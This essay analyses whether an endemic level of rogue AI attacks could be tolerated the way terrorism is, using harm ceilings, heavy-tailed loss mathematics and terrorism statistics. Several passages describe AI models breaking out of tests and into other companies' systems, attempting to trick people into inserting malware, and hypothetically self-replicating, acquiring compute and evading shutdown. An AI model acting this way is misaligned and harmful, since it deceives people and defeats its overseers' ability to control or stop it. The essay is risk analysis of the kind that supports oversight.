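# Harm ceilings and whether any level of rogue AI could be tolerated

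## What it means to tolerate a level of attack

Some governments, including Britain's, treat terrorism as a permanent condition. They expect several attacks or serious plots in an ordinary year, fund police and intelligence agencies to stop as many as they can, and carry on when one succeeds. In September 2026, the banner above Counter Terrorism Policing's *Man jailed for sharing violent terrorist videos* (2026) gave Britain's national threat level as "severe", which officially means that an attack is highly likely.

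Suppose that every year several AI systems escape their developers' control and attack companies, power grids or people, and that defenders stop most of them and repair the damage done by the rest. Whether a society could live with this as Britain lives with terrorism depends largely on the harm ceiling, which is the most damage that one attack or one actor can do, whatever sets the limit. Terrorist attacks have so far stayed small enough for states to absorb. AI systems acting on their own might have a similar ceiling, or they might copy themselves, help start an epidemic or build more capable successors, in which case the worst attack could be one from which nobody recovers.

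### The managed-threat doctrine

A managed-threat doctrine is a policy of keeping a threat low enough to live with instead of trying to eliminate it. The reasoning is that elimination would demand too much. In Britain, for example, most terrorists now act alone or in small groups, without orders or material help from an organisation. The Home Office's *CONTEST* (2023), the British counter-terrorism strategy, warns that someone like this who has decided to attack and has the means may do so quickly and without warning. To catch every one of them in time, the state would have to watch far more people than it has the resources to watch, and probably more than a free society would accept.

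Suppression takes fewer resources, and it works on part of the problem. British agencies and police disrupted 39 late-stage plots between March 2017 and July 2023. Excluding terrorism related to Northern Ireland, nine attacks got through between the 2018 and 2023 editions of the UK's counter-terrorism strategy, killing six people. The last step of the argument is that the state can bear the few attacks it fails to stop because each does limited harm.

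No British minister says outright that some terrorism is tolerable. The foreword to the UK government's counter-terrorism strategy calls every death from terrorism a tragedy and promises to ensure that terrorists do not succeed. But the strategy's stated aim is to reduce the risk from terrorism "so that people can go about their lives freely and with confidence", and the 2011 edition, *Counter-terrorism strategy (CONTEST)*, has the same wording. The government's spending also fits a goal of reducing the risk rather than ending it. According to the Home Office, success in "suppressing the most serious terrorist threats" allowed the government to move money and staff to other dangers, chiefly hostile states. A government that meant to bring terrorism to zero would have kept them on counter-terrorism. The same document judges that the risk is rising again, so a level of terrorism that has been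 brought under control may rise again once the pressure eases.

The doctrine depends on how often attacks happen and how bad one of them can be. *Responsible Counterterrorism Policy* (Mueller and Stewart, 2014), a paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, separates these in its formula for the benefit of a security measure. The formula multiplies the probability of a successful attack without the measure, the losses from such an attack, and the share of the risk that the measure removes. The paper gives the example of a dangerous bend in a road, where warning signs make accidents rarer, a crash barrier makes each accident less harmful, and either may be worth the money.

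Police mostly act on warning signs, which helps them reduce the number of attacks but generally not their severity. Two of the four strands of CONTEST, Britain's counter-terrorism strategy, aim to reduce the number: Pursue (stopping attacks) and Prevent (stopping people from becoming terrorists). Prepare, which covers the emergency response, limits the damage once an attack has begun. Protect, which covers the security of borders and public places, does some of both. Controls on firearms and bomb-making chemicals are a large exception to the general pattern, because they have reduced severity by pushing British terrorists towards knives and vehicles. Even so, the state has much more control over the number of attacks than over how deadly they are. If attacks become twice as deadly, a government can compensate by halving their number, but no plausible increase in arrests could compensate if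 one attack in a hundred can be ten thousand times as deadly.

Computer security works in a similar way, though nobody planned it. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) puts the cost of cybercrime at trillions of dollars a year but still calls it largely manageable. Much of the defence is a continual effort to find weaknesses as early as attackers do and patch them. Many people's first instinct will be to handle rogue AI the same way, and that may be right for some kinds of incident.

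### What counts as rogue AI

Rogue AI here means an AI system that pursues its own course outside the control of its developer or operator. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) uses a similar definition: AI that has escaped human control and is pursuing its own goals. A criminal who uses a chatbot to write malware falls outside the definition because a human is still directing the attack. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how analysts might detect rogue AI from public information, makes the same distinction. It also treats "threat actor" as a label for analysts, not a claim about what the system intends, which is sensible because a system can be rogue without malice or much of a plan.

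News reports tend to conflate three events. An AI system breaks in when it gains unauthorised access to somebody else's computers. It breaks out when it gets past the barriers around a test, for instance by reaching the internet from an environment meant to have no connection. In both cases the model may still be running on its developer's machines, where the developer can switch it off. It fully escapes when a working copy of the model runs on computers that nobody supervises, so stopping the original run does not stop the copy.

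By December 2026 AI systems had done the first two. Models from OpenAI did both at once when they left a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though Scientific American reported that the damage disclosed by July was limited. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* covers further cases from August, including one in which the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported that models from OpenAI and its rival Anthropic had tried during tests to trick people into putting malware into a piece of open-source software. Sourbut wrote in October that full escape was still hypothetical "but perhaps nearby", and he put a fourth type, infiltrating an organisation from inside, in the same class.

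Epidemiologists call a disease endemic when it keeps circulating in a population without dying out or growing rapidly. Similarly, an endemic level of rogue AI is a roughly steady number of rogue systems, or of attacks by them, that defenders limit but never eliminate. A steady number of attacks doesn't require any escaped systems. Developers run their models an enormous number of times, a few runs a year go wrong, and each incident ends when somebody stops the run, as in the incidents of 2026.

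A steady number of escaped AI systems would be different. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, could learn to copy itself, obtain computing power and evade shutdown, creating a self-sustaining population that outlives its original job. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) splits the copying into exfiltration and adaptation, which roughly mean getting a copy out and coping with wherever it lands. Such a population stays level only if defenders remove copies as fast as new ones appear. If they are a little slower, it grows, and so does the number of attacks. Terrorist groups also grow by recruiting, but copying a computer file takes far less time than the years needed to raise and train a recruit.

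### What can set a harm ceiling

A harm ceiling can come from physical limits, the attacker's capability, the attacker's aims or the defenders' response. Some of these sources are more reliable than others.

A weapon's physical limits restrict how much harm an attack can do, whoever the attacker is. A knife can hurt only people within reach, and a lorry attack needs a crowd in the open, though its limit is still high, as a driver killed 86 people in Nice in 2016. An attacker who switches weapons faces different limits. A contagious disease spreads from victim to victim, so the quantity released is a poor guide to the final toll.

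Most attackers stay well below the physical limit on harm because they lack the capability to do more. The British controls on explosives work by limiting capability, and the record gives an idea of how much harm they prevent. Two bombings, in London in 2005 and at the Manchester Arena in 2017, account for three quarters of all deaths from terrorism in Britain since January 2005, by the Home Office's count. This kind of ceiling lasts only while attackers lack knowledge or money. In October 2026 Ken McCallum, head of the domestic intelligence service MI5, raised the possibility that extremist groups could use AI to develop biological weapons, according to Anadolu Agency's *UK faces rising threat from far-right terrorism, warns MI5 chief*. If he is right, AI could raise the ceiling on ordinary terrorism without any system going rogue.

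At the start of 2026, the most reassuring limit on harm from rogue AI was its limited capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, concluded that AI agents could not yet operate independently for long enough to cause a loss of control, and that models had resisted shutdown only in certain laboratory settings. They could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent computing power. But the report also said that the length of task agents could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and it was published before the break-ins of that summer. Anyone who wants to treat capability as a ceiling on harm needs a reason to think that it will stop rising, or at least that defences will improve with it.

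An attacker's aims can limit the harm it does even when its capability does not. Many armed groups want territory, recruits or a place in negotiations, and they would lose all of these if they killed without limit. The Home Office notes that most Islamist groups abroad concentrate on local goals instead of sending attackers to the West. But aims are easy to misjudge, as Israel misjudged those of Hamas before October 2023. A rogue AI that breaks into a company to complete a test has no use for a blackout or an epidemic, so it may do only the damage the task seems to require. However, developers do not choose a system's aims precisely, and Sourbut calls the science of why aims go wrong underdeveloped. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* points out that a system that seeks power would always have a reason to escape its developer, since being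 controlled reduces its power.

Fear of punishment also restrains human attackers, at least those who have something to lose. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that this restraint would not carry over to AI. Deterrence requires an opponent who notices threats, weighs costs and changes course to avoid retaliation. A highly capable AI system that can copy itself and secure its own computing power may do none of this, and sanctions, lawsuits and even military force might then lose their effect. The argument concerns a system that does not yet exist, and a self-preserving AI might weigh costs carefully. Still, the burden of proof seems to fall on anyone who counts deterrence among the limits on AI attacks.

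The defenders' response is the last possible source of a ceiling. Police shoot the attacker, surgeons save the wounded, and engineers disconnect the infected network. How much this limits the damage depends on speed and on somebody having the authority to act. Both are doubtful when an AI has escaped. *Signals in the Noise* observes that existing methods of threat intelligence assume opponents who work at human pace and within human organisations. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that when agents from many organisations operate in an open network, no single party can shut down all of it. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a pessimistic scenario exercise in which the players unplugged all the servers and still judged themselves beaten, because a few copies of a superintelligent system had survived. If the surviving copies had been of a less capable system,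 they might only have been a nuisance that defenders hunted down over the following years.

We cannot tell from a long record of bounded attacks which of these limits kept them bounded. Mueller and Stewart observe that no terrorist attack before or since has done even a tenth as much damage as those of 11 September 2001, which they consider an aberration. They argue that people who expect much worse should explain why terrorists would suddenly become so much more competent. That was a fair demand to make about terrorists in 2014, but it is weaker where attackers' competence has been doubling at regular intervals, because the largest loss so far is a ceiling only if whatever limited past attacks stays in place.

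### Tolerable and unavoidable

People who say that society will have to live with rogue AI may mean that some level of attack is tolerable or that it is unavoidable. A level of attack is tolerable if its expected harm stays within what a society accepts, given what it would have to give up to reduce the harm further. It is unavoidable if nobody has the means to reduce it. Mueller and Stewart use falls from tall buildings as an example of a harm that people tolerate although they could avoid it. These falls kill a few thousand Americans a year, and the country could prevent them by closing every building above the ground floor, but it would never do so. Their figures also include Iraq, where war killed about one civilian in 1,150 each year between 2003 and 2008. Most civilians could do nothing about that risk, but nobody would call it tolerable.

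Regulators in several developed countries generally reject a hazard that kills more than one person in 10,000 a year, or on a stricter view one in 100,000, and accept one that kills fewer than about one in a million. Terrorism killed one person in 4 million a year in the United States from 1970 to 2012, including 2001, and one in 5.9 million in Great Britain. Mueller and Stewart conclude that this risk is acceptable and that expensive efforts to reduce it further are hard to justify. If saving a life is worth $14 million, the roughly $100 billion a year that the United States spends on domestic counter-terrorism would have to prevent about 7,000 deaths annually to pay for itself.

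Defenders of the spending can reply that deaths are few because the spending is high. Mueller and Stewart think this a considerable stretch, but their own conclusion covers only "current conditions of threat and security spending", so it doesn't show what would happen without the spending. Their figures also show how much the tolerability of the risk depends on a ceiling on the harm one attack can do. In 2001 alone the American risk was one in 101,000, just about at the stricter limit. An attack ten times as deadly would have raised it to roughly one in 10,000, which regulators reject almost everywhere, with no change in the number of attacks that year.

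Governments cannot eliminate terrorism, but what remains is usually small enough to accept, so it rarely matters whether a policy treats that level as unavoidable or as tolerable. Rogue AI could be unavoidable without being tolerable. Escaped systems might prove impossible to eradicate at any price governments would pay, while each one that remained carried some chance of causing a catastrophe. Their persistence would not be evidence that the level was tolerable. If a level is tolerable, the next pound may do more good on road safety, but if it is unavoidable and intolerable, the money has to go into preventing the first full escape or into lowering the harm ceiling in advance, with vaccines, spare transformers and computers that a rogue system cannot rent.

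## The mathematics of a tolerable attack rate

If a society accepts a loss of L a year, and an attack does harm μ on average, the number of attacks it can tolerate each year is

tolerable rate = L / μ

A country that accepts 70 deaths a year from attacks that kill two people on average can tolerate 35 attacks a year. Both inputs are hard to determine. The accepted number of deaths, L, is a political choice, though regulators of other hazards have set many precedents. The average number of deaths per attack, μ, covers attacks that mostly haven't happened yet, and if a few of them could be enormous, the average may depend mainly on their size.

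### How much loss regulators accept

Regulators consider a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 generally too high and a risk of 1 in a million acceptable. Mueller and Stewart's *Hardly Existential* (2010) traces these bands to particular decisions. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets a nuclear plant add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' existing risk of accidental death, or about 1 in 2 million a year. Regulators in Britain, Japan and New South Wales chose 1 in a million for people living near nuclear or other hazardous sites. A review of 132 American decisions on cancer-causing substances found that federal agencies always acted once the yearly risk exceeded 1 in 700,000.

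A risk between the two bands is tolerable only if whoever creates it keeps it as low as reasonably practicable. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) set out this scheme in 1992 in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations*. In practice, it means paying for further precautions until the next one would cost far more than it is worth.

The bands don't account for benefits, which is a weakness. Traffic accidents kill about 1 American in 8,000 a year, which is on the unacceptable side of the line, but Americans keep driving because it is useful to them. A rogue AI attack doesn't benefit its victims, but the industry that produced the AI may benefit them a great deal, and people will disagree about how much extra risk those benefits justify. The examples below use the cautious figure of 1 in a million, or 8,000 deaths a year worldwide.

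Mueller and Stewart place terrorism in the acceptable band by averaging deaths over several decades. A reader commenting on *Terrorist Attacks and Comparable Risks, Part 1*, a 2010 post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, pointed out that this average depends heavily on how many years are counted. Doubling or halving the number of years barely changes the yearly figure for road deaths, but starting the terrorism record in 1933 cuts its yearly figure roughly in half, because most of the deaths happened on one day in 2001.

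### The average loss and the ceiling

The simplest model of losses like these is the Pareto law. If X is the harm done by one attack, m is the smallest harm that counts and a is the tail exponent, then for any x above m

P(X > x) = (m/x)^a

With m = 1 death and a = 1, one attack in ten kills more than ten people and one in a thousand kills more than a thousand. The mean is a·m/(a − 1) when a is above 1 and infinite when a is 1 or less. In the infinite case, each attack still does finite harm, but the average never settles as more attacks are recorded, because eventually one is large enough to raise it again.

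Sorting the attacks by size into tenfold bands (1 to 10 deaths, 10 to 100, and so on) shows why the change happens at 1. Each band holds 10^a times fewer attacks than the one below it, but those attacks are ten times as deadly. If a is 1.4, each band adds 40% as much to the mean as the band below, and the total soon stops growing. If a is 1, every band adds the same amount. If a is 0.7, each band adds twice as much as the one below it, so most of the expected harm comes from the largest possible attacks.

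Some attacks are not possible, of course, since nobody can kill more people than there are. Suppose there is a harm ceiling H, and count any attack that would have gone past it as doing exactly H. With m = 1 the mean becomes

1 + (H^(1 − a) − 1) / (1 − a)

or 1 + ln H when a is exactly 1. The table gives the result for a ceiling of 3,000 deaths, about the toll of 11 September, and for one of 8 billion, which is roughly everybody. The tolerable rates assume that the world accepts 8,000 deaths a year.

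| Tail exponent | Mean deaths per attack, ceiling 3,000 | Mean deaths per attack, ceiling 8 billion | Tolerable attacks a year, ceiling 3,000 | Tolerable attacks a year, ceiling 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 2,350 | 2,290 |
| 1.0 | 9.0 | 24 | 890 | 340 |
| 0.7 | 34 | 3,100 | 230 | 2.6 |

(Leaving out the attacks that would pass the ceiling, instead of counting them as H, lowers the two means for 0.7 to about 24 and 2,200 and hardly changes those for 1.4.)

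With an exponent of 1.4, close to the usual fit for deaths in terrorist attacks, raising the ceiling from 3,000 deaths to the whole of humanity lowers the tolerable rate by only 3%. With an exponent of 0.7, the same change lowers it from 230 attacks a year to fewer than three. So if a society cares only about expected deaths, the ceiling strongly affects the tolerable rate when the exponent is near or below 1, and matters little otherwise.

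Half of the attacks behind the mean of 3,100 deaths kill fewer than three people, and about 30% of the mean comes from the one attack in 8.6 million that kills everyone. A record of a hundred such attacks would typically show an average of a few dozen deaths. A government that estimated μ from that record would set the tolerable rate roughly a hundred times too high, and it would probably not discover the error for a very long time.

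Exponents this low are common among catastrophes. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, collect estimates of 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses, about 0.7 for some storm losses and 0.6 to 0.7 for nuclear accidents, the same range as for cyber losses. Studies of pandemic deaths also put the exponent below 1. Chen and Wang defend infinite-mean models against the objection that the world's money is finite, so no real loss can have an infinite mean. They argue that the unbounded model often fits the data better, and that cutting it off can give answers that depend on where it is cut off, as in the bottom row of the table.

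Estimating the exponent takes a lot of data. A standard method, the Hill estimator, uses only the largest losses, commonly the top 1% to 5%. It measures how far each lies, on a logarithmic scale, above the smallest loss in that group, and the exponent is one divided by the average distance. A record of a hundred attacks therefore provides at most five usable losses. Even a record of more than 40,000 bank losses from fraud, errors and similar causes gave an ambiguous answer. The estimated exponent was below 1 in six of eight lines of business, but the difference was statistically significant in only two. There have been only a handful of rogue AI incidents, too few to estimate an exponent, so any evidence about the ceiling will have to come from studying what such systems could do.

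### Limits on large accidents

The average number of deaths is the same whether one accident kills a thousand people or a thousand accidents kill one each. Some regulators consider the large accident worse, and also limit how often accidents that kill N or more people may happen. In Britain, HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) proposes treating the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is more likely than 1 in 5,000 a year. Burnup and Smith, two safety consultants, note that HSE sets clear boundaries for the risk to an individual but offers only guidance on the risk to groups. For sites that handle dangerous substances, the Netherlands long used a stricter guideline, which allowed accidents with ten or more deaths at most once in 100,000 years and accidents with a hundred or more at most once in 10 million years.

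Both limits can be written as a line, C/N^k, and the yearly frequency of accidents with N or more deaths must stay below it. Engineers usually extend the British figure with k = 1, so that an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare. The Dutch guideline uses k = 2, so the same accident must be a hundred times as rare. The argument for k = 2 is that a big disaster does damage beyond its death toll, by overwhelming hospitals and destabilising governments. One objection is that a death in a crowd is no worse for the person who dies, and a rule that counts it as worse can favour a policy that kills more people overall.

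The choice matters a great deal for heavy-tailed attacks. At r attacks a year, the Pareto law gives a frequency of r/N^a for attacks with N or more deaths. If a is smaller than k, that frequency exceeds the limit once N is large enough, however small r is, and only a ceiling on harm can prevent this. Under a rule of the Dutch type, this is true even for an exponent of 1.4. Raising the ceiling from 3,000 deaths to 8 billion then cuts the permitted number of attacks by a factor of about 7,000, compared with a cut of 3% under the average. These limits were set for single industrial sites, so their value of C shouldn't be applied to a worldwide threat, but the factor of 7,000 is the same whatever C is. A society whose aversion to disasters grows faster than the number of deaths therefore needs to know the ceiling on almost any heavy-tailed threat.

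### Sharing the losses

Companies usually deal with rare, large losses by sharing them through insurance. If the tail is heavy enough, this can make things worse.

Suppose two firms each face an independent loss of at least £1 million, following the Pareto law with an exponent of 1. Alone, each has a 20% chance of losing more than £5 million. If they agree to split the total, that chance rises to 24.4%. Sharing halves the size of each loss but exposes each firm to both of them. With ordinary losses, the halving matters more at the amounts that would ruin a firm, so sharing makes ruin less likely. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, proved that for independent Pareto losses with an infinite mean, pooling makes a firm more likely to run out of reserves, however much it holds. They also showed that this cannot be true for every level of reserves when the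 mean is finite, apart from the trivial case in which all the losses are always equal.

The theorem's conclusion can still hold for real losses, which all have some ceiling and so a finite mean. In the example, any ceiling of £9 million or more leaves both percentages unchanged. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2024), in *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models*, show more generally that a similar preference for not pooling remains when losses have a high enough ceiling. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025) describes an extension to independent Pareto losses that are not all alike.

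The theorem's implications for what people should do are less clear. It compares the chances of losing more than a given amount. *On convex order and supermodular order without finite mean* (2025) argues that the theorem's surprising conclusion comes from a change in what "less risky" means. A safer bet is normally one that stays closer to its mean, but when the mean is an infinite loss, it is better to be further from it. The 2022 proof comes with the related caveat that a risk-averse person's expected utility is minus infinity with or without the pool, so someone who judges by expected utility has no reason to prefer either.

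An insurer with fixed reserves, though, is mainly concerned with the chance of running out, and the result gives it a good reason to refuse to cover losses with a very high ceiling. Chen and colleagues find that handing such losses to an outside party that can bear more risk may still benefit both sides. For attacks on companies or power grids, that party would presumably be the state, but there is no outside party for a loss that falls on the whole world.

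### Irreversible harm

All of this assumes that people are around afterwards to bear the loss and rebuild. In an average, good years offset bad ones, but no good years follow an irreversible harm such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI. For these harms, the useful quantity is the hazard rate, the chance per year that the event happens if it hasn't happened yet.

Suppose there are 100 attacks a year and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of an irreversible outcome, which gives a hazard rate of 0.1% a year. The chance of such an outcome within t years is 1 − (1 − 0.001)^t, or about 10% over a century and 63% over a millennium. If the outcome is extinction, everyone alive runs a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the level that regulators reject almost everywhere. Reducing that risk to 1 in a million a year would mean allowing only one attack every ten years. No one could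 confirm the figure of 1 in 100,000 by experience, because it would take about 300,000 attacks without an irreversible outcome, or 3,000 years at this rate, to be reasonably sure that the true chance was no higher.

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, build a general rule on this kind of arithmetic. A gambler who risks everything on each bet will eventually go broke if he keeps playing, however small his chance of losing each time. They infer that a society should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable. They also argue that the harm from ruin is infinite because it is permanent, so no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it. They therefore reject cost-benefit analysis for such risks and require whoever proposes the activity to show that it is safe. The rule is meant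 for harm that can spread through a whole system. Taleb and colleagues leave small amounts of nuclear power to cost-benefit analysis because a reactor accident stays fairly local.

The first step of the argument is sound if the hazard stays constant, but a hazard can fall. If the 0.1% yearly hazard halves smoothly every decade, the total risk over all future time is only about 1.4% (or 2.0% if it halves in a single step at the end of each decade). After a century the yearly hazard is about 1 in a million. If the hazard instead doubles every decade, the total risk passes 63% in about 61 years. A falling hazard limits the total risk only if it falls fast enough. If it falls only in inverse proportion to the time elapsed, the total risk still approaches 100% eventually, though it stays low for many thousands of years.

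A constant rate of attacks, each with some chance of causing irreversible harm, makes such harm almost certain eventually, but a falling rate may not. A society willing to run a 1% risk in total could not tolerate any constant hazard forever, however small. It could tolerate a shrinking one if each generation either cut the number of attacks or made each attack less likely to end in disaster. On these terms, an endemic level of rogue AI would be acceptable only temporarily, while the hazard was falling.

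The claim that ruin is an infinite harm is harder to defend. If it were, a 1 in 10 chance of ruin and a 1 in a billion chance would have the same expected harm, and there would be no reason to spend anything on reducing the first to the second. Refusing a technology can also carry some chance of ruin, for instance if it would have stopped a pandemic, and then the rule forbids both using it and refusing it. Taleb and colleagues avoid part of this problem by treating some natural risks as having practically zero probability, because life on Earth has survived trillions of natural variations. That introduces a threshold, and somebody has to estimate which side of it a given risk falls on. The argument does still support having governments limit the total risk of irreversible harm over time, as well as the risk in any one year.

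### The dismal theorem

Taleb and colleagues assume that ruin is possible and ask what follows. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman showed that not knowing how bad things could get may be enough to undermine the usual calculations. He called this result the dismal theorem.

Suppose that future growth in consumption follows a bell curve, in which extreme outcomes are vanishingly rare, but nobody knows how wide the curve is. Economists have to estimate the width from limited past data. Once they allow for the chance that their estimate is wrong, their forecast has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme outcomes are no longer so rare in it, even though growth itself follows a bell curve.

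The second step is that an extra pound is worth more to people the poorer they are. In the standard model, its value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. In Weitzman's set-up, this value grows faster than the probability of such poverty shrinks. The expected value of a pound set aside for the future is then infinite, so society should be willing to give up almost anything today to insure itself. More data make the tail thinner, but never thin enough to make this expected value finite.

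Weitzman removed the infinity by putting a floor under consumption, tied to the value society places on its own survival, and found that the answer depended heavily on that value. In one of his examples, society values survival at 1,000 times a year's consumption and faces a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. It should be willing to give up 83% of its consumption to eliminate that chance. If the multiple is 100, roughly what studies imply for one person's life, the same formula gives 33%. Nobody has much idea which multiple is right for a civilisation, so the calculation gives policymakers little guidance.

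The economist William Nordhaus thought the theorem's assumptions were too special to rely on so heavily. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he gives the example of an asteroid that the world could deflect for $10 trillion. If the value of consumption has no limit, people should pay that even when the chance of a collision is 1 in 10 to the power of a million. Nobody would, and Nordhaus concludes that near-zero consumption must be extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

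He also tested whether the tail is heavy enough for the theorem to apply. In his simplified version, the theorem holds only if the degree of risk aversion is greater than one plus the tail exponent for falls in consumption. Using output as a stand-in for consumption in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, he found an exponent of about 4.2 for large falls over ten years and about 2.4 for the very worst falls. Even with the lower exponent, risk aversion would have to exceed 3.4, and Weitzman thought 2 was plausible.

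This is decent evidence about wars, revolutions and commodity crashes, but weaker evidence about a disaster that strikes everywhere at once. Data of this kind cannot include a global collapse. The most extreme observations all come from Liberia, which collapsed while most of the world went on trading and could send aid.

Weitzman and Nordhaus agree more than they seem to about the importance of a ceiling. Weitzman wrote that the only legitimate way out of the theorem is "strong a priori knowledge that restrains the extent of total damages", meaning a harm ceiling that people have good reason to believe in beforehand. Nordhaus thought he had found one for the climate, since ice-core records suggest that a doubling of carbon dioxide could not warm the planet by more than about 12°C. Warming of that size would still be terrible, but a limit of this kind is enough to stop the theorem from applying.

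Whether harm has a ceiling depends on the hazard, and people who accept similar mathematics can reach very different answers. Taleb and colleagues made genetically modified crops their leading example of a ruin risk, because modified genes could spread through ecosystems and nobody could recall them. Weitzman thought a catastrophe from the same crops extremely unlikely, reasoning that evolution has already tried countless combinations of genes and that today's wild plants outcompeted the rest. He listed "runaway computer systems" among a few other possible catastrophes, but did not work out how bad they could be.

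Nordhaus offers a practical way to tell whether extreme outcomes matter to a decision. A town near a geological fault might plan for the worst earthquake in 100 years and ban building within 100 metres of the fault. It should then repeat the exercise for the worst earthquake in 1,000 years, in 10,000 years, and so on. If the distance levels off, the town can ignore even rarer earthquakes. If it keeps growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, the rarest earthquakes determine the decision. He adds that if no policy could prevent the worst outcomes, they should not affect the choice of policy.

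A government could do the same with rogue AI by raising the assumed ceiling step by step. Quicker patching and better monitoring are probably worth paying for whether the worst attack kills ten people or ten million. Preventing a particular kind of AI system from being built may be justified only if the ceiling is very high, so a government would need evidence about the ceiling before making that decision.

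## The historical record of terrorism

Terrorism is probably the best-documented threat that governments limit without eliminating. Most attacks are small. In 2025 terrorists killed 5,582 people in 2,944 incidents, the lowest figures since 2007, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global terrorism falls to a decade low but Western fatalities surge* (2026). That is about two deaths per incident, and one death for every 1.5 million people in the world, slightly below the 1 in a million annual risk that regulators usually accept. ASIS International's *Terrorism Incidents and Deaths Dropped in 2025* notes that there was no large-scale global attack that year.

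One quiet year is poor evidence about the harm ceiling, which depends on rare attacks that are hundreds of times as deadly as these.

### The largest attacks and the rest

*On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) found that large and small terrorist attacks fit a single pattern. Before then, most researchers had treated an attack like 11 September as an outlier, with little connection to the bombings and shootings that happen every week. The paper used a database of attacks worldwide from 1968 to June 2006, of which 9,101 were deadly. Those attacks killed an average of 4.35 people each. The database counts each attack on a single target in a single city as one entry, so 11 September appears as three, the largest being New York, with 2,749 deaths.

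They fitted a power law to the 547 attacks that killed 12 or more and got an exponent of 2.38, give or take 0.06. This exponent belongs to the density, which describes how common attacks with exactly x deaths are. The tail exponent describes attacks with more than x deaths. Adding up all the larger sizes lowers the exponent by one:

density ∝ x^(−2.38), so P(X > x) ∝ x^(−1.38)

An attack ten times as deadly is about 24 times as rare. This pattern held through the end of the Cold War, the spread of suicide bombing and the disappearance of many terrorist groups. Small attacks became more common, but severe ones came about once a week on average both before and after 1998, an unusually steady rate for human conflict.

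Because the tail exponent is above 1, a higher ceiling would add little to the average death toll. But some kinds of attack have heavier tails. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) put the tail exponent at about 0.93 for attacks before 1998, most of which were international. If that is right, the largest possible attacks dominate the expected harm from international terrorism. Clauset and Woodard warn against relying on subsets of the data like this one, because how the database's compilers chose attacks affects the result.

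Clauset and Woodard also asked whether an attack the size of 11 September should have been a surprise. They took 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007, removed the one on New York, fitted curves to the rest and calculated the chance of at least one attack that large. A simple version of the calculation starts with the 994 attacks in those 40 years that killed ten or more people. With a tail exponent of 1.4, about one in 2,600 such attacks should kill 2,749 or more. The chance that at least one of the 994 would do so is then 1 − (1 − 1/2,600)^994, or about 32%.

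Their full method repeats the fit on 10,000 random resamplings of the record to allow for uncertainty about the exponent. The power law gave a probability of 30%, or 35% when they also let the starting point of the tail vary. The stretched exponential and the log-normal, which fall away faster at very large sizes, gave 19% and 11%, which are still too high for a single such event to be a statistical outlier.

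None of these curves has a ceiling. They fit the recorded attacks about equally well and diverge only at sizes no attack has reached. If the power law holds up to a million deaths, the chance of such an attack in 40 years is about 1 in 10,000. Under the log-normal, the chance is much lower. Cutting the power law off at 10,000 deaths would hardly affect the fit, because no recorded attack comes close to that. The data are compatible with a ceiling just above 2,749 deaths and with no ceiling at all.

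Treating the largest recorded attack as the limit has also failed once. Apart from the September 2001 attack on New York, the deadliest attack in the database is the 2007 bombing of Sinjar in Iraq, which killed about 500 people. A ceiling set in August 2001 at the worst attack then in the database would therefore have been exceeded more than fivefold within a month.

The estimates assume that the causes of terrorism stay roughly the same over time, which is unlikely in the long run. The record also excludes attacks that police and intelligence agencies prevented, so the exponent describes terrorism under suppression, and nobody knows what it would be otherwise.

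Clauset and Woodard used the same method to forecast 2012 to 2021. If attacks continued at the 2007 rate of about 2,000 a year, the chance of another attack the size of 11 September was 19% to 46%. With 400 attacks a year it fell to between 4% and 12%, and with 10,000 a year it rose to between 64% and 94%. No such attack happened in those years, but this is only weak evidence against the forecast, because at the 2007 rate an attack that large was less likely than not. The forecasts show a benefit of suppression that an average conceals. Every attack is another chance of a very large one, so a government that prevents small attacks also makes a catastrophe less likely, even if it cannot change how severe attacks are.

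### The bathtub dispute

In *Terrorism and Bathtubs*, Mueller and Stewart argue that the risk from terrorism is acceptable despite 11 September. Terrorists killed 3,463 people in the United States from 1970 to 2016, an average of 74 a year, or about 1 American in 4 million. By comparison, about 1 in 725,000 drowned in a bathtub in 2011. Western Europe's rate of terrorism deaths was 1 in 3.5 million. The rate was much higher in Northern Ireland, at 1 in 52,000 a year from 1970 to 2015, which is between the 1 in 10,000 that regulators generally reject and the 1 in a million that they accept.

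Islamist terrorists killed about six people a year in the United States between 2001 and 2017. People do little about risks this low, even when they bring no benefit. Parents get few warnings about bathing babies, although babies and infants account for about half of bathtub drownings. A disease that kills six people a year benefits no one, yet it attracts little research money. Mueller and Stewart would give Islamist terrorism a similar priority.

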